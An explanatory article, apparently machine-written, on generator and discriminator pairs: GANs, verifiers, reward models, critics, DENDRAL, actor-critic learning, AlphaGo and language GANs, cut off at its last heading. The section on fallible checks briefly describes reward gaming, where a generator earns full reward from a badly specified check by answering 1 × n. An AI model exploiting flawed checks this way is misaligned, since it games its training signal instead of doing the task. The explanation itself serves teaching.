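# Generator and discriminator pairs as architectures for machine reasoning

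## What are a generator and a discriminator?

In machine learning, a generator is a model that proposes candidate outputs, such as images, game moves, answers or proofs, and a discriminator is a model that judges them. The terms became familiar through generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In a GAN, the generator imitates real data, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data rather than the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

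The same division of labour is now common in work on language models, usually under other names. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) pairs a "generator" with a "verifier". *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms "proposer and verifier". "Discriminator" is the broadest term for the part that judges, and the narrower terms below all name kinds of discriminator.

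### Language models and reinforcement learning

Most of the generators that matter here are language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To write, the program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, as *Definitions*, a glossary for students of the field, explains. The numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities are its parameters, usually written $\theta$, and training adjusts them. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce a different answer each time, so one model can supply many candidates. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that a model that writes from left to right has no built-in mechanism for correcting its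 own errors, and a solution that goes wrong early can soon become unrecoverable.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which outputs that earn a higher reward become more likely. The model produces some outputs, each output receives a number, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, state the aim for single answers as maximising

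$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(q, a)],$$

the average reward $R$ over questions $q$ and the answers $a$ that the model draws for them. The formula leaves open where $R$ comes from. It can come from a fixed rule, from a person, or from a discriminator.

### Verifiers, reward models and critics

A *verifier* judges a candidate by estimating the probability that it is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines it as $V(y \mid x) \approx \Pr(c = 1 \mid x, y)$, where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the proposed reasoning and $c = 1$ means that the reasoning is correct. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs by drawing 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each one by whether its final answer was right, and training a second model to predict the label. A few of the labels were misleading because some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

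A verifier that learns from final answers is called an outcome reward model. A process reward model judges each step instead. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* multiplies the step probabilities, so a chain of ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being right has only about a 60% chance of being right.

A *reward model* is a discriminator whose score serves as the training signal for a generator. The most common sort learns from people's choices between two answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

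$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change that chance, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. A higher score means people would probably prefer that answer, but both answers may be wrong.

The names overlap in practice. Researchers use the term "outcome reward model" even when the model only picks among finished answers and isn't used for training. The same network can also be used for both.

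A *critic* states in words what is wrong with a candidate. The models in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) take a question and an answer and return a plain-text critique, with comments attached to quoted passages of the answer. The word has an older meaning in actor-critic learning, a standard family of RL methods, where the critic is a network that predicts how much reward to expect and returns only a number. *Critique-RL* (2025) combines the two, with a model that writes critiques inside what the paper calls a "two-player actor-critic framework".

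### Finding the factors of 391

Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 391. The generator can be anything that proposes pairs of roughly the right size. The discriminator multiplies each pair and checks whether the result is 391.

The generator proposes 11 × 37, which equals 407, and the check rejects it. The generator then proposes 13 × 31, which equals 403, and 19 × 21, which equals 399. The check rejects both.

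A bare "no" would rule out three pairs and leave every other pair as likely as before. The products rule out more. If 13 divided 391, it would also divide the difference between 391 and 403, because 403 is a multiple of 13. The difference is 12, so 13 is ruled out. Similarly, 407 is a multiple of 11 but is 16 too large, and 16 is not a multiple of 11, so 11 is ruled out. The last failure is the most useful because 399 is 3 × 7 × 19. It is 8 too large, and 8 is not a multiple of 3, 7 or 19, so all three are ruled out.

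One of the two factors must be below 20, since 20 × 20 is 400, so some prime below 20 must divide 391. Neither 2 nor 5 does, because 391 ends in 1, and of the rest, only 17 does. The generator proposes 17 × 23, which passes the check because the product is 391.

So far the rejections have improved the answer to one problem without changing the generator. Reinforcement learning uses them to change the generator itself. Suppose the generator had drawn those four pairs independently, and a pair earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Yang and colleagues describe one widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the pair 17 × 23 gets +1.73 and each failed pair gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful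 pair more likely and the other three less likely.

If all four had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the generator would have learned nothing. Training on 391 alone would only teach it that number's answer. The hope is that training on thousands of different numbers teaches it to guess better in general, for example by paying attention to the last digit.

Trying each small prime in turn is a quicker way to factor 391 than a generator-discriminator loop. But as the numbers grow, checking a factorisation stays quick, while finding one does not. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the extreme case of a product of two 1,000-digit primes, where checking a proposed factorisation takes a split second but finding it is practically impossible.

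### When it judges, what it judges, and what it returns

A discriminator may act during training or at run time, when someone is using the system. At run time, the generator's parameters usually stay fixed, and the discriminator either selects among candidates or sends one back for another try. For example, Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one their verifier scored highest. During training, the discriminator's judgements are used to change the generator's parameters, and the discriminator may not be needed afterwards. Once a GAN is trained, for example, its generator makes samples without the discriminator.

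The two uses can reinforce each other. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment in which a fixed verifier commented on answers, the generator revised them, and training rewarded the generator when its last version was correct. The success rate of the last version rose by 33% in relative terms. The success rate of the first version, written before any comments, rose by roughly 30%, so the generator had learned to achieve much of the loop's gain in a single pass.

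It also matters whether a discriminator judges resemblance to real examples or correctness. A GAN's discriminator judges resemblance, which is a sensible standard for pictures of faces because the goal is a fake that nobody can tell from a photograph. Resemblance is not enough for a proof, because a false proof can look just like a true one. The multiplication check tests correctness directly, so it needs no collection of real factorisations for comparison.

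Calling a model a verifier does not settle whether it judges correctness or resemblance. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (Saeed, Tse and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator to outline prostate tumours on scans and describes its output as a likelihood of correctness. In the discriminator's initial training, though, experts' outlines count as fully correct and the generator's count as incorrect, however good they are. This most directly trains it to tell an expert's outline from a machine's, which is a judgement of resemblance. Resemblance may be a decent stand-in for correctness where experts are reliable. Reward models built on human preferences fit neither description well, because they predict approval.

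Finally, discriminators differ in what they return. The table shows the four forms as they would apply to the rejected pair 19 × 21.

| What comes back | For 19 × 21 | What the generator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Wrong | Drop this pair |
| A score | 8 away from the target | Rank this pair above 13 × 31, which is 12 away |
| A written objection | 399 is 8 too large, so 19 cannot be a factor | Drop every pair that contains 19 |
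| A gradient | None, since whole numbers cannot shift by a tiny amount | For an image, alter each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score |

A gradient is a list of such directions, one for each number in the output, and GANs depend on it. Language-model systems mostly use the other three forms, often mixed. For example, the verifier in *STRIDE* (2026) writes a single assessment, from which a program extracts a score for each step and an overall verdict. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls a verifier "discriminative" if it returns a number and "generative" if it writes text, but both kinds are discriminators in the wide sense.

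### When the check can be wrong

Multiplication is an error-free check, but few tasks have one that good. Yang and colleagues note that for creative writing or open-ended questions, developers use learned reward models and language-model judges, whose scores "remain proxies for the intended objective".

Suppose a learned model replaced the multiplication and had learned from its training examples that correct pairs give the right last digit and about the right size. It would accept 17 × 23, which is 391, but also 3 × 127, which is 381. The share of wrong candidates that a verifier accepts is its false acceptance rate, and the loop behaves differently once that rate is above zero.

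Extra proposals can never hurt if the check is exact, but if it is fallible, each one is another chance for a wrong answer to outscore the right one. Cobbe and colleagues found that their system's accuracy rose as they drew up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggest that a longer search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Training makes the problem worse, because a generator rewarded for a wrong answer such as 381 will produce more answers like it.

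Verifiers also reject correct answers. *VerifyBench* (2025) tested verifiers across several sciences and found that the specialised ones were the most precise in what they accepted, but missed correct answers and had trouble with varied phrasing. Hand-written rules, like learned models, can make this mistake. V and colleagues give the example of a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

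A check can be badly specified even if its calculation is correct. It is easy to forget to require that both factors be larger than 1, and without that condition the check accepts 1 × 391. A generator in training could then get full reward by answering 1 × n for every number n, without ever factoring anything.

A score can be correct and still mislead. Suppose the task is to factor 391, and each guess is scored by how close its product is to 391. The guess 13 × 30 scores better than 17 × 22, because its product is only 1 away rather than 17. But 17 × 22 already contains one of the two correct factors, and 13 × 30 contains neither.

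### The claim under examination

The case for generator and discriminator pairs rests on the claim that repeatedly proposing and judging answers can reach ones that a single pass of the generator does not. Saeed and colleagues write that ordinary inference typically gives one prediction, whereas reasoning requires generating several plausible candidates, judging each, and searching for the best.

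In its weak form, the claim is close to trivial. Anyone allowed several guesses and a perfect check will do better than with one guess, as long as the right answer is sometimes among the guesses. Even here, that condition matters, because a discriminator cannot select an answer the generator never proposes. When Snell and colleagues gave a model extra computation at run time on competition mathematics problems, they saw very little benefit on the hardest questions.

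On a stronger reading, the loop must also beat other ways of using the same amount of computation. Snell and colleagues compared a smaller model, given extra computation at run time, with a model about 14 times larger. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate questions, but on the hardest questions, using the computation to train a larger model was more effective. The figures are dated because they come from a model in Google's PaLM 2 family, which has long since been overtaken, but the comparison is still the right one to make. "Single pass" is now a less clear baseline, because a language model can write out a long chain of reasoning, with attempts and corrections, before it gives one answer.

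When a generator proposes factors of 391, the discriminator can check them by multiplication, which is exact and independent of the generator. When a language model judges its own work or another model's, the judgement comes from much the same training as the proposals, so only experiments can show whether it adds anything the generator lacked.

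## Which earlier systems split proposing from judging?

Since the 1960s, some programs have used one part to propose answers and another to judge them. In the early ones, neither part learned anything. Programmers wrote both by hand and called the method generate-and-test.

### DENDRAL

DENDRAL, which began at Stanford in 1965, inferred the structure of organic molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer. This instrument bombards a sample with electrons, which break its molecules into fragments, and records the mass and abundance of each kind of fragment. The chemist must then work out which molecule would break up in that way. The chemical formula narrows the possibilities but still leaves many. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, in *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, count 698 chemically stable structures with the formula C₈H₁₆O, even excluding those with rings.

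Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) call DENDRAL's method "plan-generate-test". A planner searched the spectrum for patterns of peaks that chemists associate with particular groups of atoms. It listed the groups that seemed to be present and those that seemed to be absent. The generator then produced every structure that contained all the groups on the first list and none on the second. It relied on an algorithm by Joshua Lederberg that enumerates every ring-free arrangement of a set of atoms exactly once and uses no chemistry except the number of bonds each atom forms. Buchanan and colleagues compare it to the part of a chess program that lists the legal moves.

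The discriminator came last. A program called PREDICTOR simulated the spectrum that each remaining candidate would produce. A scoring function then rejected any candidate whose important predicted peaks were missing from the real spectrum, and ranked the others by how many peaks they explained.

For 4-octanone, the planner cut the 698 structures to two. The test then rejected the wrong one, because it should have produced a fragment of mass 100 and the real spectrum had no peak at that mass. The test did worse on 3-octanone, where the planner left three candidates and the scoring function ranked a wrong one first. The wrong structure earned an extra point for predicting a peak at mass 72. The real spectrum of 3-octanone has that peak too, but PREDICTOR's rules did not predict it for the correct structure.

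The planner did most of the pruning in both cases, but a separate test was still useful because, as Lindsay and colleagues explain, the theory of how molecules break up usually can't predict much until a structure is complete. Some tests also take too much computation to run on more than a few candidates.

Few chemists ever used the system. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that it made an important contribution only when it returned between about a dozen and a hundred candidates. With fewer, the chemist could probably have solved the problem without it, and with a thousand or more, the problem was still virtually unsolved.

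They also warn that most problems have no generator as good as Lederberg's. They briefly consider a generator of English sentences, but object that there are far too many sentences and that the obvious ways of generating them ignore meaning. Language models have since weakened the second objection considerably, but they don't guarantee, as DENDRAL did, that every structure consistent with the constraints will appear in the list.

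### Actor-critic learning

When DENDRAL got an answer wrong, people studied the output and rewrote the rules. Actor-critic learning automates this correction. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983), Barto, Sutton and Anderson used two simple learning elements to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart. The actor chooses which way to push the cart, and the adaptive critic predicts future reward.

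The task is hard because feedback comes late. The system receives a penalty only when the pole falls or the cart runs off its track, and the push that caused the failure may have come much earlier. The adaptive critic fills the gap by giving every state $s$ a value $V(s)$, its estimate of the total reward still to come. After each push, the cart and pole move to a new state $s'$, a reward $r$ arrives (usually zero), and the system calculates the temporal-difference error

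$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if things turned out better than the adaptive critic expected.

Suppose a fall costs 1 point and the pole is leaning, with $V(s) = -0.40$. The actor pushes the cart back under the pole. Nothing falls, so $r = 0$, and the new state has a value of −0.20. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the error is

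$$\delta = 0 + 0.95 \times (-0.20) - (-0.40) = +0.21.$$

Both elements learn from this number. With a learning rate of 0.1, the adaptive critic raises its estimate for the old state by 0.021, from −0.40 to −0.379. The actor makes the push it just tried more likely in that state. If the chance of that push was 50%, a typical update might raise it to about 53%. If the pole had fallen instead, $\delta$ would have been −1 + 0.40 = −0.60, so the critic would have lowered its estimate and the actor would have made the push less likely.

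The adaptive critic thus learns from its own later predictions. It doesn't drift because real penalties enter the calculation whenever the pole falls, and their effect spreads back to earlier states over many attempts. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a forerunner of the technique in 1959. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later connected it to dynamic programming, a standard way to solve problems with delayed consequences when an accurate model of the system is available.

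### Curiosity and predictability

In actor-critic learning, better predictions help the actor, but in 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system in which the two parts work against each other. His 2019 paper, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, recounts how a controller network chooses actions and a second network, the world model, predicts the results. Training reduces the world model's errors, but the controller is rewarded for those errors. The controller therefore learns to seek out situations that the world model can't yet predict. Once the world model has learned them, they no longer bring a reward and the controller moves on. This "artificial curiosity" was meant to make a learning system explore without any outside reward.

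A controller rewarded for its world model's prediction error could collect reward forever by watching random static on a television, since nothing can predict static. In 1991, Schmidhuber published a fix that rewarded the controller for the model's improvement instead of its error. The controller then gets no reward for watching static, because the model's predictions never get better.

Schmidhuber argues that a GAN is a special case of the 1990 design, with the controller as the generator and the world model as the discriminator. In this case, the controller's only action is to produce an image from random noise, and in a fixed share of trials a real image from a training set replaces it. The environment returns 1 if the image is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and the world model predicts which. A generated image will almost always get a 0, so the controller causes the world model's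 largest errors by producing images that look real, for which the world model predicts a 1.

Schmidhuber's set-up and a GAN match almost exactly. But a GAN labels an image by where it came from, so a generated image that copied a training image would still count as fake, while Schmidhuber's environment would return 1. Such copies should be rare enough not to matter. The argument is convincing about the shared principle but less so as a claim about who invented GANs, because the environment that turns curiosity into imitation is a large part of the idea behind GANs.

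Predictability minimisation, which Schmidhuber introduced in 1991, is a different contest, between an encoder network and a predictor. The encoder turns an image into a code, a short list of numbers between 0 and 1. The predictor tries to guess each number from the others, and the encoder learns to make it fail. If two numbers always agree, the predictor can infer one from the other, so the encoder does better by making them carry separate information. Ideally, the numbers become statistically independent, so the probability of an image is the product of the probabilities of the numbers in its code.

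Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished GANs from predictability minimisation in their 2014 paper. They wrote that the earlier method was not a minimax game, in which one side maximises the quantity that the other minimises, and that its competition only kept a network's internal units independent while the network learned some other task. Schmidhuber replies that there was no other task, and quotes a 1996 paper in which the encoder maximises essentially the same function that the predictors minimise. He appears to be right about that, though an early variant did include a decoder that reconstructed the image, which may explain the disagreement. But he also says that, to his knowledge, no paper on predictability minimisation mentioned using it to generate new data, which is the purpose of a GAN.

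A 1997 version of artificial curiosity dropped the fixed roles. Two competing halves of one system jointly proposed experiments and bet on their yes-or-no outcomes, and the loser gave up reward to the winner. They settled each bet by running the experiment, so neither half decided who was right.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game without error, however badly either player judged the position during play. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used these outcomes to train both a generator and a discriminator.

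Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the program in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. A policy network looks at the board and gives each possible move a probability. A value network looks at the board and estimates who will win. The search then explores possible continuations thousands of times, each time starting from the current position and following the moves with the highest value of

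$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}.$$

In the form that AlphaGo's successor used, the search follows the move with the highest value of $Q + cP\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}/(1+N)$. $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is its probability from the policy network, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the count for all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant. Early on, $P$ has the most influence, so the search first explores the moves that the policy network proposes. As $N$ grows, the second term shrinks and $Q$ counts for more. When the search reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, and the search uses that evaluation to update $Q$ for every move that led there. AlphaGo averaged the evaluation with the result of a fast playout, in which a much simpler policy played the game to its end. After the search, the program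 chose the move it had explored most.

The original AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from playing itself, and it searched only once its networks were trained. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) present in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, put the search inside the training loop. A single network supplies both the move probabilities $p$ and the value $v$, and the program plays against itself, searching before each move. The search produces improved move probabilities $\pi$, based on how often it explored each move, and the finished game produces a result $z$ of +1 or −1. Training then minimises

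$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p,$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term moves the value towards the actual result, and the second moves the proposals towards what the search preferred. The next search starts from better proposals and better judgements. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

Both papers measured how much search adds using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. In the 2016 tests, the full program on one machine was rated 2,890 and the policy network alone 1,517. Search was rated 2,416 with playouts but no value network, and 2,177 with the value network but no playouts, so combining the two ways of judging positions worked better than using either alone. The full AlphaGo Zero program was rated 5,185, and its network without search 3,055. These gaps are very large, but the versions with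 search also used far more computation per move, so the results don't show how a much larger network without search would have done with the same computation.

In the 2016 paper, self-play produced a policy network that beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of their games. The search still worked better with the weaker, human-trained network, which shows that a generator that is better at giving one answer can be worse at supplying candidates. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest that human players consider a more varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on the single best one.

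### Are GANs a kind of actor-critic method?

Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, noticed that information flows the same way in both designs. Only the discriminator, which receives real images, and the critic, which receives the reward, have direct access to outside evidence. The generator and the actor learn only through them.

A GAN can be described exactly as an actor-critic system in a reinforcement learning problem. The actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows at random either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 if it showed the real one. The critic, which predicts the reward from the image, is the discriminator. The actor must not see the real image in advance, or it could copy it, and it must not update when the environment shows a real one. The critic also needs a GAN's loss function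 instead of the usual squared error.

The comparison fails for the reward, because the actor's images can't change the environment's choice between real and generated images. If the two are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5 for every possible actor, so the actor can't improve it. The discriminator can't learn this from examples. It learns that realistic features go with reward, so the actor adds them. The reward doesn't rise, so the discriminator gives them less weight, and the actor has to change again. This cycle makes a GAN adversarial. In the pole-balancing task, a better push does keep the pole up, and the adaptive critic raises its estimate accordingly.

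Another difference is that the 1983 system sends its actor a single number, $\delta$, while a GAN's discriminator sends its generator a gradient. Later actor-critic methods for continuous actions, such as how hard to push, are closer to GANs because they send the actor a gradient of the predicted value. Pfau and Vinyals warn that these methods and GANs can fail in similar ways. An actor that follows a wrong value estimate may never explore the actions that would correct that estimate.

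Remedies for training problems in actor-critic methods don't always work for GANs. Actor-critic methods often store past experience and train the reward predictor on a mixture of old and new experience. Pfau and Vinyals tried the equivalent with a GAN by keeping old generated images for the discriminator, but they could not get correct samples even for simple distributions.

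## How do generative adversarial networks work, and why did they not carry over to text?

In a GAN, the generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a sample, such as an image, and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues put both networks' aims into one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

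The first average is taken over real samples and the second over generated ones. Neither logarithm can exceed zero, and the sum is close to zero when the discriminator gives real samples values near 1 and generated samples values near 0. Training the discriminator therefore raises the sum, and training the generator lowers it.

Training alternates between the two networks. In each round, the program draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly to raise the objective. It then draws new random numbers and adjusts the generator's parameters slightly to lower the objective. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator update per generator update. Training the discriminator to its optimum each time would take too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit a limited set of real images.

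### The best discriminator and what the generator then minimises

Hold the generator fixed, and let $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ be the probability that it produces $x$ and $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ the probability of $x$ in the real data. Each possible $x$ contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best discriminator:

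$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

Now put $D^*$ back into the objective. If $m$ is the average of the two distributions, then $D^* = p_{\text{data}}/2m$ and $1 - D^* = p_{\text{gen}}/2m$. The 2 in each denominator contributes $-\log 2$, which makes $-\log 4$ in total, and the objective becomes

$$-\log 4 + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{m}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{gen}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{gen}}}{m}\right].$$

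The last two terms add up to twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is zero only when they are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they don't overlap at all. The generator therefore does best against a perfect discriminator by reproducing the data distribution exactly.

Suppose there are only two possible images, A and B. In the data, 80% of images are A, but the generator produces each half the time. The best discriminator gives A a value of 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, and B a value of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The generator's loss is $\log(1 - 0.62)$, or about −0.96, for an A and about −0.34 for a B. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the generator towards A. As A becomes more common among the generated images, its value falls and B's rises. When the generator also produces 80% A, the values are 0.8/1.6 and 0.2/0.4,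 both exactly 0.5. The discriminator can then do no better than chance, and changing the mix of images would not lower the generator's loss.

### Mode collapse, vanishing gradients and cycling

This smooth path to 0.5 depends on the discriminator catching up after every small change to the generator. If the discriminator stays fixed at 0.62 for A and 0.29 for B, the generator does best by producing only A. The best discriminator then gives A 0.44 and B 1, and if it stays fixed there, the generator does best by producing only B. This cycle can continue indefinitely, with the generator making only one kind of image at a time.

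Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned about it. They called it "the Helvetica scenario", in which too many different values of $z$ lead to the same image, and advised against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

A discriminator can also be too accurate for the generator to learn from. Photographs and a generator's images each make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so the two sets may hardly overlap. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that if they don't overlap, some discriminator separates them perfectly. In the paper's experiments, the researchers froze a generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, and its error quickly fell to zero even when the generator's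 images were already very good. If the discriminator outputs 0 for a generated image and for every image close to it, the gradient vanishes and the generator gets no signal for how to improve.

Goodfellow and colleagues partly fixed this by training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. Both versions have the same end point, but the new one gives a stronger gradient when the discriminator confidently rejects an image. If $D$ is 0.01, the gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score has magnitude 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the old version. This helps only if the raw score still varies from one image to the next.

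Even a GAN with a single parameter in each network can fail to converge. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) studies one in which the real data are always the number 0, the generator always outputs a number $\theta$, and the discriminator's score is a straight line with slope $\psi$. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1. The discriminator learns to score larger numbers lower, so its slope becomes negative and $\theta$ decreases. When $\theta$ reaches 0, the generator is perfect, but the slope is still negative and pushes $\theta$ below 0. The slope must become positive before $\theta$ can rise again. With alternating updates, the two parameters circled the solution in stable loops and showed no sign of reaching it.

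### The Wasserstein loss and R3GAN

In the same one-number example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a poor guide because it doesn't shrink as the generator gets closer to the real data. If $\theta$ is anything other than 0, the real and generated data don't overlap, so the divergence is $\log 2$ whether the generator is off by 100 or by 0.01.

*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes this informally as the minimum cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance. In an example of the same kind, *Recognition and Synthesis of Object Transport Motion* (2020) shows that the Wasserstein distance is simply $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as the generator improves. The discriminator no longer returns a probability. It learns a score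 that is as much higher on average for real samples as possible, subject to a limit on how steeply the score can change. (The paper calls this network a "critic", but it returns only a number.)

*Wasserstein GAN* reports that training no longer needs a careful balance between the two networks, that mode collapse is much rarer, and that the loss tracks the visible quality of the images. The original method limited the discriminator's steepness crudely, by clipping every parameter to a small range, which also made the discriminator weaker. A later version penalised slopes that differed from 1, but Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that this penalty leaves a slope in place even when the generator is perfect, so it keeps pushing the generator off the solution.

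Huang and colleagues' own model, R3GAN, penalises any slope in the discriminator, on both real and generated images. In the one-number example, such a penalty shrinks $\psi$ as the generator approaches 0, so the circles become a spiral that ends at the solution. R3GAN also scores each generated image relative to a real one, using $D(G(z)) - D(x)$, which in effect puts a boundary around every real image. An ordinary GAN can have a single boundary between real and fake, and its generator can succeed by moving every image just past it, possibly to the same place.

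They tested the changes on a set of images with 1,000 equally common types. With only the penalty on real images, training broke down under either loss. With both penalties, the ordinary GAN loss produced 693 of the 1,000 types and the paired loss produced all of them.

The new loss by itself improved image quality only slightly. Researchers usually measure quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, a standard GAN, and removed its many tricks, which resulted in an FID of 12.46 on a collection of faces. The new loss lowered this to 11.65, and more modern network designs then lowered it to 7.05, slightly better than the original StyleGAN2's 7.52 after the same amount of training. With full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The loss mainly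 helped by keeping training stable without the tricks, which made it possible to replace the networks.

By then, diffusion models had displaced GANs in most general-purpose image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, so it doesn't need to keep two competing networks in balance. A GAN still has the advantage of producing an image in a single pass. Huang and colleagues report that R3GAN compares favourably with diffusion models by FID on several standard image collections, though these are a narrower test than generating whatever a user describes. They blame the GAN's decline partly on outdated network designs. GANs remain in use for specialised work. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used R3GAN to produce synthetic images of embryos because real ones were scarce.

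### Why words block the gradient

The gradient that a GAN depends on is as useless for words as it was for the whole-number factors of 391. No word lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the generator can't make the small change that the gradient describes.

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this by treating writing as a reinforcement learning problem. Each word is an action, and the reward for a finished text is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is real. The generator can be trained with this number alone, so no gradient has to pass through the words.

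The discriminator can judge only complete texts, however, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which words earned it. Yu and colleagues borrowed a solution from game-playing programs. To judge a word in the middle of a text, they had the generator finish the text $N$ times from that point and averaged the discriminator's scores:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(\text{completion}_n).$$

AlphaGo's playouts evaluate unfinished games of Go in much the same way.

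SeqGAN's generator was first trained by maximum likelihood, the usual method for language models, which adjusts the parameters to make the real next word as probable as possible. Adversarial training was then supposed to correct a weakness of this method called exposure bias. During maximum likelihood training the model always continues real text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike any it was trained on.

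Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on artificial data from a randomly initialised network, so they could calculate exactly how probable each generated sequence was. They measured the average negative log-probability, where lower is better. Random sequences scored 10.31, the maximum-likelihood model 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to say whether each of 60 poems was by a person or a machine. The experts attributed 60% of the real poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the maximum-likelihood model's. But training was delicate, because the discriminator's signal became misleading if the generator changed too much between updates to the discriminator.

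### Quality without diversity

If a measure is based only on how probable each sequence is, a model that writes the same excellent sentence every time will get a superb score. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this flaw mattered by adjusting temperature, a setting that can be changed without any training. A language model gives each possible next word a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 concentrates the probability on the most likely words, so the text becomes more polished and less varied.

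On Yu and colleagues' artificial data, where lower scores are better, the maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 at normal temperature, a little worse than in the original paper. At a temperature of 0.4 it scored 5.50, while the best of the four GANs in the comparison scored 6.91. At a temperature close to zero its score improved to 4.58, but it produced the same sequence repeatedly.

Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. On a collection of news articles, the maximum-likelihood model beat every GAN at every level of diversity. The setup favored the GANs, since the researchers built their own version with improvements from several earlier papers and tried 300 configurations of it, but only a sixth as many of the maximum-likelihood model. The variety of the GAN's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.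 The best configurations had long maximum-likelihood training beforehand and the lowest learning rates, so adversarial training changed them the least.

*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports that a GAN without any such pre-training came much closer than earlier GANs to matching a maximum-likelihood model. It did slightly better on one measure of overall consistency, but somewhat worse on consistency between neighbouring words. Another measure suggested that the maximum-likelihood model wrote more varied text. These results gave researchers little reason to accept the extra difficulty of training a GAN.

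### A roundabout way to maximise likelihood

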